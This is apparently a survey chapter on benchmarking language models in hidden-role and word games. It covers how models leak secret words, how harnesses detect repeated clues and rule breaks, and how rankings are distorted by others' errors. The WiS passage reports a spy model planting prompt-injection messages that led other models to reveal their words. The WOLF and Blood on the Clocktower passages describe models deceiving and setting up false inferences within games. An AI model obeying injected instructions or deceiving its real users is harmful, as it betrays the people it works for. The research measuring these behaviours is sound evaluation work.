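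A caught Chameleon guessed the word in 63% of games when a Citizen had named it in the discussion and in 15% when nobody had. These figures exclude games in which any player had already given the word as a clue. He and colleagues checked 40 of the leaks in the discussion by hand. A Citizen stated or confirmed the word in 36 of them, and in the other four it was only one of several possibilities.

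The gap between 63% and 15% probably overstates how much naming the word helps the Chameleon. The two groups of games may also differ in which models played and how specific their clues were. In the rugby game, for instance, a competent Chameleon would have known the word from "scrum" and "ruck" before the discussion began. On the other hand, naming the word would nearly always lose the game against a strong Chameleon. Some of these Chameleons were clearly weak, since they missed the word in more than a third of the games where a Citizen had named it.

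Citizens also did badly when one model filled every seat. For each of the ten models, the Chameleon won between 90% and 100% of these games, so the Citizens won at most 10%. With uninformative clues and random votes, they would win about 19%, because they would catch the Chameleon one time in five, and it would then guess the wrong word 15 times out of 16. These results agree with those of Karabag and colleagues, who used different prompts and had no discussion.

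In Spyfall, six of the ten models named the location outright in 19% to 82% of the games they played on the side that knew it. In 15 of the 91 games with such a leak, the spy had already named the location. Excluding those games, the range is 11% to 78%. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o are not among the six, so they kept the secret much better here than in Chameleon's discussion.

### Did the models know who was listening?

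He and colleagues point out a weakness in their own test. The prompt contains no explicit warning that the Chameleon reads what the Citizens write, although the rules list the Chameleon among the players in the discussion and its messages appear in the transcript. A model might have treated the discussion as private to the Citizens.

This objection has some merit. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o kept the word out of every clue, evidently following the requirement to hide it. They also mostly avoided naming the location in Spyfall, where the spy takes part in the questioning throughout. They failed mostly in the one stage where the task changes from hinting to explaining, and a one-sentence warning might prevent much of this.

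But a player who follows the game shouldn't need the warning. The Citizens don't know who the Chameleon is, so they can't exclude it from their discussion, and they can read its messages in the transcript. Working out who can read a message is part of what these games are supposed to test. Warnings don't always work, either. Karabag and colleagues' prompt told players twice that an obvious word could give the secret away, but their models' clues still gave it away. This evidence is indirect, since judging how much a hint reveals is harder than avoiding writing a particular word.

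The 70% and 96% are therefore best read as how often these two models disclose the word when nobody reminds them of the audience. They don't show that the models can't keep it secret. Replaying the same games with that reminder added would show how much of the problem comes from overlooking the audience.

### Why a vocabulary question misses this

A vocabulary question might give the clues "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout" and ask which sport they describe. GPT-5-mini's sentence in the discussion is accurate and clearly explained, so it would get full marks. It is a mistake in the game only because the Chameleon can read it. Grading with an answer key means comparing a reply with the right word, regardless of who else sees the reply.

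Asking for a definition has the same limitation. The clearest definition gets the best mark, but describing the word that clearly loses the game. A test designer could instead ask for a vague description, as DEEP does, or score what an uninformed listener guesses, as SNEAK does. Either can expose an overly specific clue, but both stop after one message. Scores on FANToM, the question set about what people in a conversation know, help predict which models in SocialGym give the secret word as a clue. But the two strongest models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o, would have passed a check for the word at that stage. They leaked it in the next stage, when they had to explain their suspicions to a group that included the Chameleon.

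## Avoiding repetition and other rule breaks

Most versions of Who is the Spy forbid players to repeat an earlier clue. Without this rule, a spy could copy the previous player and blend in without knowing anything about the civilians' word. *Exploring Large Language Models for Word Games* describes a game in which three players had "bear" and the spy had "lion". The first player described a furry forest animal that likes to climb trees, and the second gave almost the same clue. A model that reasoned through the clues took the match as evidence that both had "bear". It was right, but a spy could have produced the same match by copying the first clue.

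The rule against repeating clues becomes harder to follow as the game goes on. Six players who lose one member per round need 15 different clues over three rounds: six in the first, five in the second and four in the third. *Inferring Latent Intentions* allows play to continue until two players remain, so a full game needs 18. The first speaker can choose any feature, but by the third round the others have probably used the safe ones, which fit both words. A late speaker has to choose among features that may expose it as the spy or reveal the civilians' word to the spy.

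A fixed question set doesn't pressure a model to avoid repetition, because each answer is scored separately. If 15 questions each asked for a feature of tigers, a model could answer "stripes" every time and get full marks.

In one game from *Is Your LLM Really Mastering the Concept?*, three civilians with the word "tiger" faced two spies with "lion". One civilian described a silent stalker that takes its prey with stealth and bursts of speed. The last speaker, DeepSeek-v3, described a solitary hunter that uses strength and agility against large prey. The judge expelled it for repeating the earlier clue, which left two civilians against two spies, and the spies won. According to the study, DeepSeek-v3 could perhaps have listed a hundred features of a tiger in answer to a direct question. The judge's decision was also debatable, because neither of the other civilians had mentioned that tigers,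 unlike lions, hunt alone.

### How a harness detects a repeat

The simplest check for repetition, matching identical text, catches a copied sentence but misses it if one word is changed. If the secret word is "owl", a search for those letters also flags "bowl" and "growl", while a search for the whole word misses "owls". Neither search finds a translation or "o-w-l".

In some games, such as Taboo, one player describes a word for a partner to guess without saying that word or any on a list of related words. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "ugly", which the player must describe without saying "displeasing", "despicable" or "unattractive". A program can reliably check for the listed words, but it would miss unlisted synonyms such as "hideous".

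A harness can also count shared words or characters. The clues "a ball used on a green field" and "a ball kicked on grass" share three of their eight different words, an overlap of 0.38, although they mean nearly the same thing. The clues "It lives in the sea but breathes through its lungs" and "It lives in the sea and breathes through its gills" share eight of twelve, an overlap of 0.67, but the last word distinguishes a whale from a shark. A cutoff that catches the first pair would also forbid the second. Counting characters works better for the secret word in Chinese, where most words have only a few characters and a harness can ban all of them. Banning the letters of an English secret word would rule out nearly every sentence.

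Similarity scores compare meaning instead of spelling. A program called an embedding model turns each clue into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For two clues with vectors $a$ and $b$, the usual score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

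This should catch the two football clues. The cutoff is hard to set because all clues in a game describe the same thing or something close to it, so even honest clues will resemble each other. The lungs and gills clues would probably still look like duplicates.

A language model can judge how much new information a clue adds. In *Is Your LLM Really Mastering the Concept?*, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored each clue's novelty from 0 (a complete repeat) to 1 (entirely new), and people then reviewed the scores. The judges' instructions give "a ball kicked on grass" a score of 0.4 when it follows the clue about a green field, because only the kicking is new. Judging costs about $0.80 per game.

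The resulting averages are among the few measurements of repetition in these games:

| Model | Novelty as civilian | Novelty as spy | Win rate as civilian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.74 | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.67 | 0.71 | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 68.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0.83 | 0.84 | 66.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.76 | 0.81 | 64.1% |

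The two models with the least novel clues won most often as civilians, although all six win rates are within five points of each other. According to the study, this is because an overly creative clue can make its speaker look like the spy. Novelty is therefore a poor measure of how well a model plays, at least once its clues are novel enough to avoid expulsion. The novelty averages also depend on speaking order, because the first speaker has nothing to repeat and gets full marks for any clue. They probably understate repetition too, since the harness filters out clues that fail the check.

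When the judges scored the animal games three times, the average novelty score barely changed (standard deviation 0.014). Individual verdicts can still be unreliable, however, and a single one can expel a player. Human reviewers corrected 3.1% of the scores. If corrections were equally likely for every clue, about 38% of games with 15 clues would contain at least one wrong novelty score, though many of these errors would be too small to change the verdict. Human players failed the checks more often than the models did, which the study attributes to people knowing less about many of the words. The rule therefore tests a player's knowledge of the word as well as its attention.

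Some harnesses use the prompt to try to prevent repeats. After the first round, the harness in *Exploring Large Language Models for Word Games* prompts players for features that nobody else has mentioned. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), who trained models on the game in *GIFT*, told each player to make its clues clearly different from its own earlier ones.

### Penalties and the WiS platform

Once a harness detects a rule break, it can request a new reply, skip the turn, substitute a default move, expel the player or end the game. *Exploring Large Language Models for Word Games* uses the mildest option, in which a referee requests a new clue and records the type of violation. Retries keep the game intact, but they give players that break rules extra attempts, so the results must include the number of retries.

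*WiS* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents a public platform where people enter their own agents (programs built around a language model) in games of Who is the Spy. Each game has six players, including one spy. A clue may not repeat any earlier one or contain the player's own word, and players may not skip a turn, which includes staying silent for more than ten seconds. After each round of clues, a judge imposes a harsh penalty by eliminating everyone who broke a rule. The survivors then vote. An invalid vote counts only as an abstention, and a tie eliminates nobody. The spy wins if it survives three rounds or if fewer than three players remain.

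A rule break can decide the game before anyone votes. If the spy repeats a clue, the civilians win without identifying the spy, and if civilians repeat one, the spy gets closer to winning without fooling anyone.

Fouls also affect the points. A winning spy gets 12 points. If the civilians catch the spy in the first round, the surviving civilians share 12 points, which is 2.4 each for five players. If one of them has already fouled out, the other four get 3 each, so they gain from their teammate's foul. The civilians share only 8 points if they catch the spy in the second round and 4 in the third, and the spy keeps the rest. For each correct vote, a civilian gains one extra point and the spy loses one.

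The platform ranks agents by total points, after subtracting one point per game. The average player scores two points per game, a net gain of one, so playing more games raises its rank even if it never improves. In a competition with 204 agents, Hu and colleagues also found that some leading entrants weren't using the model they had declared.

Hu and colleagues report foul rates for four models, none of which committed a foul in ordinary play. That result depends on how close a paraphrase the judge allows. The researchers then had the spy plant instructions in its clues (prompt injection). In one such message, the spy told the others that the game was over and that they should state their words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's foul rate rose to 73% and Qwen2.5-72B's to 5%, while GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B still committed no fouls.

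A second message, which claimed that nobody was allowed to vote for the speaker, caused few fouls but did more damage, cutting the civilians' win rates from 83–100% to 19–33%. The samples were small and the models are now old. Even so, the harness penalized players who obeyed the first message but allowed the spy's messages, because those messages broke none of the rules the judge enforced.

### Errors in the MindGames competition

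MindGames was a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. *MINDGAMES* (2026), by its organisers and participating teams, covers 944 agents from 76 teams. The agents played four games:

- Secret Mafia is a six-player version of Werewolf with two Mafia, a Doctor, a Detective and two plain Villagers.
- In Codenames, two teams of two compete to find their words on a board of 25. A spymaster gives a one-word clue and its teammate guesses.
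- In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide troops among battlefields.
- In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each player chooses whether to cooperate with each of the others.

| Game | Games in final stage | Share with an error, first stage | Share with an error, final stage | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret Mafia | 882 | 77.9% | 50.3% | Two invalid votes in a row eliminate the player; the harness corrects invalid Doctor or Detective actions |
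| Codenames | 879 | 85.4% | 38.6% | An illegal clue loses the game |
| Colonel Blotto | 1,491 | 16.5% | 8.5% | Two invalid moves in a row lose the game |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1,012 | 0% | 0% | The harness substitutes "cooperate" |

The Prisoner's Dilemma has an error rate of zero partly because its penalty turns every invalid move into "cooperate" instead of recording an error. The error rates therefore don't rank the games by difficulty.

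In Codenames, all 339 errors in the final stage were illegal clues, in which spymasters gave away hidden words directly. This is the same failure as naming the secret word in Chameleon, but in Codenames a program can check clues against the words on the board. The team STARS had its model write code to test candidate clues, but its agent still lost 17 of 69 games through illegal clues. Having the model write a check is evidently less reliable than building one into the agent.

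The Secret Mafia errors consist of 399 invalid moves and 45 attempts to protect a player who was already out of the game. The organisers attribute both to agents losing track of the game. That is clearly right for a Doctor who protects a dead player, but less clear for the invalid moves, because the organisers' breakdown classes about 80% of the failures as replies that the program couldn't read. An agent can know who is alive and still put its vote in the wrong format.

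### How other players' errors affect a rank

The organisers' main warning is that an agent can climb the Secret Mafia ranking by surviving other players' errors. Their rules make this possible in a few steps:

1. Two Mafia face four players on the village side. On the first night the Mafia kill one, which leaves two against three.
2. In the vote, a Villager gives a reply that the harness can't read. The harness asks again, and the second reply is also invalid.
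3. The harness eliminates the Villager. The sides are now equal, so the Mafia win without having deceived anyone.
4. The rating system sees only the result and raises the ratings of both Mafia agents as it would after any other win.
5. Over many games, an agent that always replies in the right format is never the one the harness removes. Agents that often make errors keep losing, and the reliable agent rises above them whether or not it is good at deduction.

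The results for agents built on small models, with under nine billion parameters, show how common this was:

| Rank and team | Games | Games with own errors | Games with others' errors | Games ended by another's error | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. RLGaming | 130 | 4 | 129 | 61 | 73% |
| 2. Tungsten | 132 | 10 | 131 | 63 | 64% |
| 3. Odyssean | 106 | 0 | 105 | 46 | 46% |
| 4. Phoebus | 122 | 11 | 121 | 58 | 48% |
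| 5. Order of the Phoenix | 132 | 111 | 92 | 53 | 14% |

Games that ended because of an error lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the usual 8 to 12. The organisers conclude that a high rank in Secret Mafia shows robustness to other agents' failures more than skill at social deduction. As a rule of thumb for other competitions, they suggest distrusting a ranking as a measure of skill if more than about 30% of games contain errors and the typical failed game ends before half its expected length.

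Odyssean made no errors and won 46% of its games, while RLGaming made errors in four games and won 73%. Other players made errors in 99% of the games each one played, and errors ended a similar share of those games. Surviving errors helps explain why both finished above Order of the Phoenix, but it can't easily explain the gap between Odyssean and RLGaming.

The column for others' errors also seems to include teammates' errors. In Codenames, the agent from the team In2AI won 39 of 69 games, and 34 of its games ended with another player's illegal clue. If the opposing team had given all 34 clues, In2AI would have won only 5 of its 31 error-free games, which is hard to believe of a leading agent. More likely, its own teammate gave some of those clues and lost it the game. Other players' errors therefore make a reliable agent lose some games as well as win others, so the 61 games in RLGaming's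 row can't all be counted as wins.

A small pool of agents made the problem worse. The seven ranked small-model agents filled 798 seats, enough for 133 six-player games, so mostly the same agents must have played each other repeatedly. One of them made errors in 111 of its 132 games. The best check would normally be to rank the agents again using only error-free games, but each of the top five had only one such game.

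### Whether rule-following belongs in the score

Results from board games suggest that following the rules and playing well are separate abilities. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested models on xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Qwen 3.7 Max lost 25.5% of its games through invalid or missing moves when it could see the board, yet it won more games than most other models. Several others almost never forfeited but rarely won.

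*Legal Is Not Good* (2026) tested two small models in a new strategy game. When they answered in free text, about 98% of their decisions were invalid. When the program let them choose only among legal moves, their poor strategy became visible, as they lost every game to a simple rule-based player and did worse than random play.

Forfeits can also make up a large part of the results. In *ChessArena* (2025), 31.1% of the games with a winner ended because a model couldn't produce a legal move, and 25.2% ended in checkmate. Readers mostly can't tell from such a win rate whether the winner played well or only avoided forfeiting.

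One reason to count rule breaks is that some rules make a game difficult. If a harness let a spymaster retry until its clue was legal, Codenames would no longer test whether the agent can hint at a word without saying it. Another reason is that whether a model follows instructions matters to anyone who wants to use it as an agent.

That argument is much weaker for formatting errors. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the program couldn't interpret 62% of faulty replies, and the other 38% were illegal moves. The size of the first group depends partly on how strictly the program reads replies, so a more tolerant program could raise a model's score without any change in the model. In a game with several players, a forfeit also changes everyone else's result.

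Schlangen and colleagues report the two abilities separately in clembench, their collection of dialogue games. "Played" is the percentage of games that a model finishes without breaking the rules in a way that stops play, and "Quality" is how well it does in those games. They also combine them into one number, for which *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\text{clemscore} = \frac{\text{average \% Played} \times \text{average Quality}}{100}$$

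Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, finished 28.57% of its games with a quality of 41.70, for a score of 11.91. A model that finished every game with a quality of about 12 would get the same score but need a different kind of improvement. The combined score is useful for a quick ranking only if both parts appear next to it.

The MindGames organisers similarly recommend that competitions separate error-free games from the rest and report how often each agent forfeits and how often its opponents forfeit. They have also released a fixed set of opponents with low error rates.

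The most sensible approach is to allow a retry for unreadable replies and report how often each model needs one, but to count clear breaks of the game's rules, such as naming the secret word, in the result. Repeated clues are harder to classify, because whether a clue is a repeat often depends on the judge's opinion. In the tiger game, a retry would have let DeepSeek-v3 give another clue and the civilians play on, and the record would still have shown the repeat.

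## Working out who the hidden opponent is

The majority side has to find the hidden player from the transcript, the record of clues, accusations and votes that a player is allowed to read. Clues are hard to score, but a vote is either right or wrong because the harness assigns the roles. A tester can therefore compare a model's voting accuracy with chance, much as with a multiple-choice question. Unlike an exam question, though, the transcript includes text from a player that may be trying to mislead the reader.

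### Suspicion as a probability

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a clue should change a player's suspicions. Take the earlier game with "guitar" and "violin", and imagine an onlooker who knows that the civilians have "guitar" but not which of the four players has "violin". Before anyone speaks, each player is the spy with probability 1/4. Player 3 then says that you can hear a whole section of them in an orchestra. Suppose that this clue is four times likelier from someone with "violin" than from someone with "guitar". The probability that Player 3 is the spy becomes

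$$\frac{4\cdot\frac{1}{4}}{4\cdot\frac{1}{4}+3\cdot\frac{1}{4}}=\frac{4}{7}$$

or about 57%, and each of the others falls to 1/7. In Chameleon and Spyfall, players on the majority side know which side they are on, so they have only three suspects. The same clue would take their suspicion of the speaker from 1/3 to 2/3.

In Who is the Spy, the players know less than the onlooker. Player 1 has "guitar" but can't tell whether that is the civilians' word or the spy's. If Player 1 is the spy, the other three all have a different word, so Player 1 should expect a clue from Player 3 to seem odd. Player 3's orchestra clue is therefore equally strong evidence against Player 1 and Player 3. Based on that clue alone, Player 1 would give itself and Player 3 a 40% chance each of being the spy, and the other two players 10% each.

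The remaining clues separate the two explanations. Player 2 said that people often sing while they play it, and Player 4 that beginners start with a few chords. Suppose that each of these is four times likelier from someone with "guitar", and that Player 1's own clue about strings and a wooden body fits both words equally well. Just before the vote, the suspicions should be as follows:

| Suspect | As seen by Player 1, who has "guitar" | As seen by Player 3, who has "violin" |
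|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 5% | 4% |
| Player 2 | 5% | 16% |
| Player 3 | 84% | 64% |
| Player 4 | 5% | 16% |

Player 1 sees one odd clue and two that match its own word, so it can be fairly sure that Player 3 is the spy. Player 3 sees odd clues from two different players. Since there is only one spy, the simplest explanation is that Player 3 is the spy. Even before it spoke, Player 3 should have put the chance that it was the spy at 40%, based on the singing clue.

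The factor of four is invented, and estimating the real one is the hard part of the game. A player doesn't know the other word, so it has to guess that word before it can judge how likely someone holding it would be to give a particular clue. The factor also depends on the opponent. A spy that has understood its position will describe something that fits the civilians' word. Its clue is then about equally likely to come from either side, so the other players learn almost nothing from it.

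### What models believed in SpyGame

In 2023, *Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models* directly tested models' beliefs about the players' identities. Using SpyGame records that stopped after the first round of clues, before anyone had voted, it asked the tested model to guess every player's word and side, including its own. The model had to name exactly one spy, and the correct answer was always itself because the tested model always played that role.

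| Tested model | Named itself as the spy | Score for the other players' sides | Score implied by the first column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-Davinci-002 | 20% | 72% | 73% |
| Text-Davinci-003 | 14% | 72% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 23% | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 17% | 72% | 72% |

Picking one of the four players at random would be right 25% of the time, so all four models did worse than chance. If each figure covers 100 games, the standard error is about four points, and only the 14% is clearly below chance. A model could score below chance if it assumes the group shares its word, because it will look for the spy among the other players.

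The scores for the other players' sides look much better, but they are no better than chance either. Suppose the score is the share of the three other players that the model labels correctly. A model that names itself gets all three right. A model that names someone else mislabels that one player and gets the other two right. If it names itself in a share $s$ of games, its score is

$$s+\frac{2}{3}(1-s)=\frac{2}{3}+\frac{s}{3}$$

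A random pick would score 75%, and a model that never suspected itself would still score 67%. The formula reproduces all four published scores to within three points, so it very likely describes what those scores measure. If so, the scores add almost no information to the first column.

The models' guesses at the other players' words are more informative, because few players would guess the right word by luck. GPT-4 scored 38% and the other models between 17% and 25%. But a model could score a third while misreading the game. If it suspects one civilian and correctly guesses that civilian's word, it has one of three words right but still believes that the other two civilians share its own. GPT-4 may often have noticed that a second word was in play without noticing that everyone else had it.

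The study also asked the tested model to predict whether the other players thought it was the spy. GPT-4 was right 67% of the time and the older models 47% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

These results make it harder to explain why GPT-4 won less often as the spy without the reasoning step (0.21 instead of 0.33) and drew slightly more votes per round (1.40 instead of 1.31). If the effect is real, the reasoning can't have helped mainly by letting GPT-4 work out that it was the spy, since GPT-4 rarely reached that conclusion. Thinking about what the other players had said may have kept its next clue closer to theirs.

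### Votes compared with chance

Newer models do much better than chance in some games. In SocialGym's version of Werewolf, He and colleagues measured the share of Villagers' daytime votes that went to a Werewolf. It was 77% for GPT-5-mini and 76% for GPT-4o, compared with 43% for random votes. Both models were more accurate on the second day than on the first, as inspections and earlier votes gave them more evidence, which is consistent with their using the transcript.

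The four smallest models were not reliably better than chance, and Qwen3-1.7B put only 16% of its votes on a Werewolf, far less than a player that ignored the discussion would. A plausible explanation is that the model repeats other players' accusations, including false ones from the Werewolves, who know which players are innocent.

Skill in one game often didn't carry over to another. Nine of the ten models had no reliable advantage over random choice in at least one of the six hidden-role games. In Resistance, a randomly chosen mission team would include a Spy 79% of the time. The three GPT models reduced this to 43–53%, while most of the freely available models stayed close to chance.

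The share of correct votes can vary even for one model in one game. GPT-5-mini's 77% comes from matches against nine other models, most of them weaker. When GPT-5-mini played both sides, its Villagers put 68% of their votes on a Werewolf.

He and colleagues then had GPT-5-mini write a strategy guide from the rules alone and revise it twice. The guide recommended "probe votes", in which a player announces a vote against someone to see who defends them. Villagers who used the guide cast only 48% of their votes against a Werewolf. When the Werewolves used it, both called for probe votes on the first day in 95% of games, and the Villagers, who had no guide, cast 82% of their votes against them. Two players pushing the same odd tactic is strong evidence that they are working together. GPT-5-mini's accuracy ranged from 48% to 82% depending on its advice and on how carelessly the other side played.

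Fu's *Who's the Impostor?* has the largest set of results for word-description games, with 90,720 games among nine models. The game is a four-player version of Who is the Spy, decided by a vote, in which the spy is called the impostor. The impostor won between 27.8% and 69.0% of games. It would win 75% if votes were random and ties were broken at random, so voters learned something from the clues even where the impostor did best.

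Models that detected the impostor more accurately tended to do better overall, with a correlation of about 0.61. However, a correlation this strong would turn up fairly often even if there were no real connection (p = 0.17). The large number of games gives precise estimates of each model's detection rate and win rate, but it doesn't help much with this question because the comparison across models has only nine data points.

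Fu also treated the votes as a network and found that a player's position in the network correlated at about 0.87 with how effectively the player formed coalitions. Some of that correlation may be automatic, since both position and coalitions reflect how players voted. More surprisingly, players who knew about the teams coordinated worse than players who didn't.

### Scoring each statement

A correct vote shows that a player suspected the right person but not which statement gave that person away. Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *WOLF*, therefore score lying and the detection of lies separately, one statement at a time. Their eight-player Werewolf has the same roles as the version by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues. After each public statement, the speaker privately records whether it was deceptive and, if so, in which of four ways:

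- omission, or leaving out relevant information
- distortion, or presenting true facts in a misleading way
- misdirection, or drawing attention to something less relevant
- fabrication, or making something up

Every other player privately records whether it thinks the statement was deceptive and rates its suspicion from 0 to 1. The harness combines this new rating $s$ with the player's earlier suspicion of the same speaker:

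$$D_{\text{new}}=0.7\,s+0.3\,D_{\text{old}}$$

If a player's suspicion stands at 0.4 and it rates the next statement 0.9, its suspicion rises to 0.75. If it then rates the following statement 0.2, its suspicion falls to about 0.37, lower than where it began. With this formula, a Werewolf can look innocent again after one bland remark, whereas under Bayes' rule the evidence from a revealing statement would remain unless something later contradicted it.

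Over 100 games, the players were hardly better than chance at detecting deception. Their judgements of whether a statement was deceptive were right about 52% of the time. Speakers marked 69.4% of all statements as deceptive, so flagging every statement would have been right 69% of the time. The players' precision, the share of statements they flagged that the speaker had also marked as deceptive, was 71% to 73%, while flagging statements at random would give about 69%.

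There may have been little difference to detect, because the two sides marked their own statements as deceptive at similar rates. Villagers marked 107 of 150 (71%), and Werewolves marked 56 of 74 (76%). Agarwal and colleagues explain that Villagers admitted to hedging and to cautious omissions, so a Villager who withholds a hunch gets the same label as a Werewolf who invents an alibi.

Players also suspected the Doctor and the Seer more than the Werewolves. On average, they rated the Doctor's statements at 61% suspicion, the Seer's at 55%, the Werewolves' at 53% and the Villagers' at 48%. The Seer and the Doctor both have reasons to hold back what they know, and the other players seem to have taken this as a sign that they were Werewolves. Suspicion of the Seer fell from 57% to 49% once it revealed what it had learned. The Werewolves won 70 of the 100 games, the village won 10, and 20 ended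 without a winner.

The sample behind these figures is unclear. The summary reports 7,320 statements, but 100 games with an average of 32.4 statements would give about 3,240, and the counts by role add up to 324. The summary also reports that Werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns, which doesn't match 56 of 74 (76%). The method is more useful than the numbers, and labels that don't rely on the speaker would improve it. A harness with access to the assigned roles could check a claim such as "I am the Seer" against them.

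### How a win can hide the skill behind it

In Spyfall, the spy has to work out the location from what the other players say. In *Microscopic Analysis on LLM players via Social Deduction Game*, Kim, Seo and Kim (2024) studied a version they called SpyGame, which is unrelated to the 2023 game of the same name. Each game has six citizens and one spy, and lasts up to nine turns. In each turn, one player questions another or accuses someone. After the first turn, the spy may reveal itself and guess the location, which ends the game at once. If the game reaches the end, everyone votes in secret, and the spy wins unless it alone receives the most votes.

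Each of four models played the spy in 21 games against citizens played by GPT-4 and 21 against weaker citizens played by LLaMA2, 168 games in all. Formatting errors were unlikely to affect the results, because the models could answer in any format and GPT-4 rewrote their answers in the one the program required.

Against the GPT-4 citizens, GPT-4 won 81% of its games as the spy, Gemini 57%, LLaMA2 52% and GPT-3.5 33%. A ranking by wins would therefore put LLaMA2 well ahead of GPT-3.5. The published percentages also make it possible to work out how each game ended:

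| Spy | Won by naming the location | Won without guessing | Lost by a wrong guess | Lost the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini | 7 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| LLaMA2 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5 | 2 | 13 | 1 |

LLaMA2 never guessed the location. It waited for the final vote in every game and won about half of them by surviving it. If all seven players had voted at random, the spy would have survived at least six votes in seven, so LLaMA2's behaviour was helping the citizens to find it. GPT-3.5 identified the location more often than LLaMA2 (in 29% of games against 10%) but won less often, because it kept guessing when it didn't know. Its main weakness was judging its own certainty, which a win rate can't show.

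To measure such skills, Kim and colleagues scored events within the game instead of its outcome. "Notice rate" is the share of games in which the spy works out the location, whether or not it says so. "Information deduction" is the share of games in which the spy guesses the location correctly without any citizen naming it outright. GPT-4 reached 62% on this measure, Gemini 30%, GPT-3.5 29% and LLaMA2 0%. "Vote rate" is the share of the citizens' votes that go to the spy, and "vote entropy" is how widely the votes are spread, since a good spy might also leave the citizens unable to agree on anyone.

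Event scores can mislead too. One measure of hiding, the "caught rate", is the share of *lost* games in which the citizens voted the spy out. GPT-3.5 had the best caught rate of the four models, 7%, and Kim and colleagues rate it the strongest at camouflage. But 13 of its 14 losses came from wrong guesses, so the citizens seldom got to vote. Its vote rate of 25%, also the best, is based on only 12 votes. This is too little evidence to say whether GPT-3.5 was good at hiding.

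Weak opponents can also keep a deduction score from measuring deduction. For instance, a LLaMA2 citizen whose location was an airplane asked another player about the maximum speed of an airplane in an emergency. Across the study, Kim and colleagues labelled 729 citizen messages, and 125 of them gave the location away like this. Against LLaMA2 citizens, Gemini's win rate rose from 57% to 90%, level with GPT-4's, because instead of combining clues, a spy only had to notice that someone had said the location.

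### Blood on the Clocktower

Most of these experiments used old or small models. The best evidence on the strongest models of 2026 comes from Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated relative of Werewolf. For *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel spent about $20,000 building a harness for the game and having models play it.

The good team is in the majority and doesn't know who is on which side. The evil team consists of a Demon and its helpers, the minions, who know each other. The players vote each day on whom to execute, and the Demon kills someone each night. Good wins by executing the Demon. Every player has a role with a special power, and much of the good team's information comes from these powers. That information can be false even when the player reporting it is honest, because some game mechanics corrupt it.

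Patel ranked the models on 386 games, in which copies of one model played the whole good team and copies of another played the whole evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, came first. Its rating was about 430 points higher than that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a gap that means winning about 92% of the games between them.

In one game, GPT-6 Astra played the evil team and Claude Opus 5.5 the good team. It went as follows:

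1. The Demon, a player called Harper, claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that receives information about who might be evil.
2. A minion called Alex had the role of Baron, whose power doesn't require it to stay alive. Alex suggested in a private message that Harper should accuse it: "I'm expendable, especially if an Undertaker can see Baron and bolster Harper." The Undertaker is a good role that learns what an executed player was.
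3. Harper accused Alex, and the good team executed Alex.
4. The real Undertaker used its power and told everyone, truthfully, that Alex had been the Baron. It concluded that Harper's information was real.
5. Harper was now the most trusted player at the table. It went on killing good players at night until the evil team won.

The Undertaker's report was true, and trusting Harper more because of it was not foolish. Whether it was justified depends on how often a Demon would betray its own minion. Suppose an honest Investigator's accusation proves correct half the time, and a Demon would give up a teammate in one game out of twenty. An honest Investigator is then ten times as likely as a Demon to make an accusation that is confirmed. If the Demon would do it in half of all games, the confirmation doesn't help the good team tell whether Harper is the Investigator or the Demon. Alex's message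 shows that the evil team expected both the check and the conclusion the good team would draw from it.

In another game, Opus 5.5 played the evil team against Opus 4.6, and one of its minions set up a false inference in advance. The good team was about to execute Jules, who was the Demon. The minion had the power to become the Demon if Jules died, and it noted in its private reasoning that the others would have no way to know. It joined the calls for the execution and proposed that, if the game didn't end afterwards, the group should next execute Harper, who claimed to be the Saint. Harper was telling the truth, and executing the Saint makes the good team lose immediately. Harper still accepted the deal as fair. The game continuing would show that Jules wasn't the Demon only if nobody could inherit the role, and Harper hadn't considered that someone could.

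Patel chose these games because the play impressed him, so they show what the models can do but not how often they do it. Even so, the play is far more advanced than that of the 2023 models that failed to notice they had a different word. In both games, an evil player reasoned about what the others would see later and how they would interpret it.

Patel also mentions limits in the models' long-term strategy and reasoning. The two losing teams show the limits in reasoning, as strong models on the good side drew firm conclusions from a single piece of evidence that the evil team had arranged. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a summary of Patel's results on a web-hosting company's blog, reports that OpenAI's models lead because they play better on the good team, where they are more sceptical of isolated evidence, and that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are almost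 equally good at playing evil. If that is right, the 430-point gap reflects skill at detecting deception more than skill at deceiving.

Clocktower Radio, a separate leaderboard for the same game, lists each model's win rates on the good and evil teams next to its overall rating. Its top two models, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, have almost the same rating, 1747 and 1743. Kimi won 76% of its games on the good team and 74% on the evil team, while MiMo won 88% on the good team and 58% on the evil team. They have played only 34 and 26 matches, so these differences could be partly luck. On the figures so far, MiMo would be the better choice for finding a hidden opponent and Kimi for playing the hidden opponent, a difference the overall ratings don't show.

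## From game results to a rating

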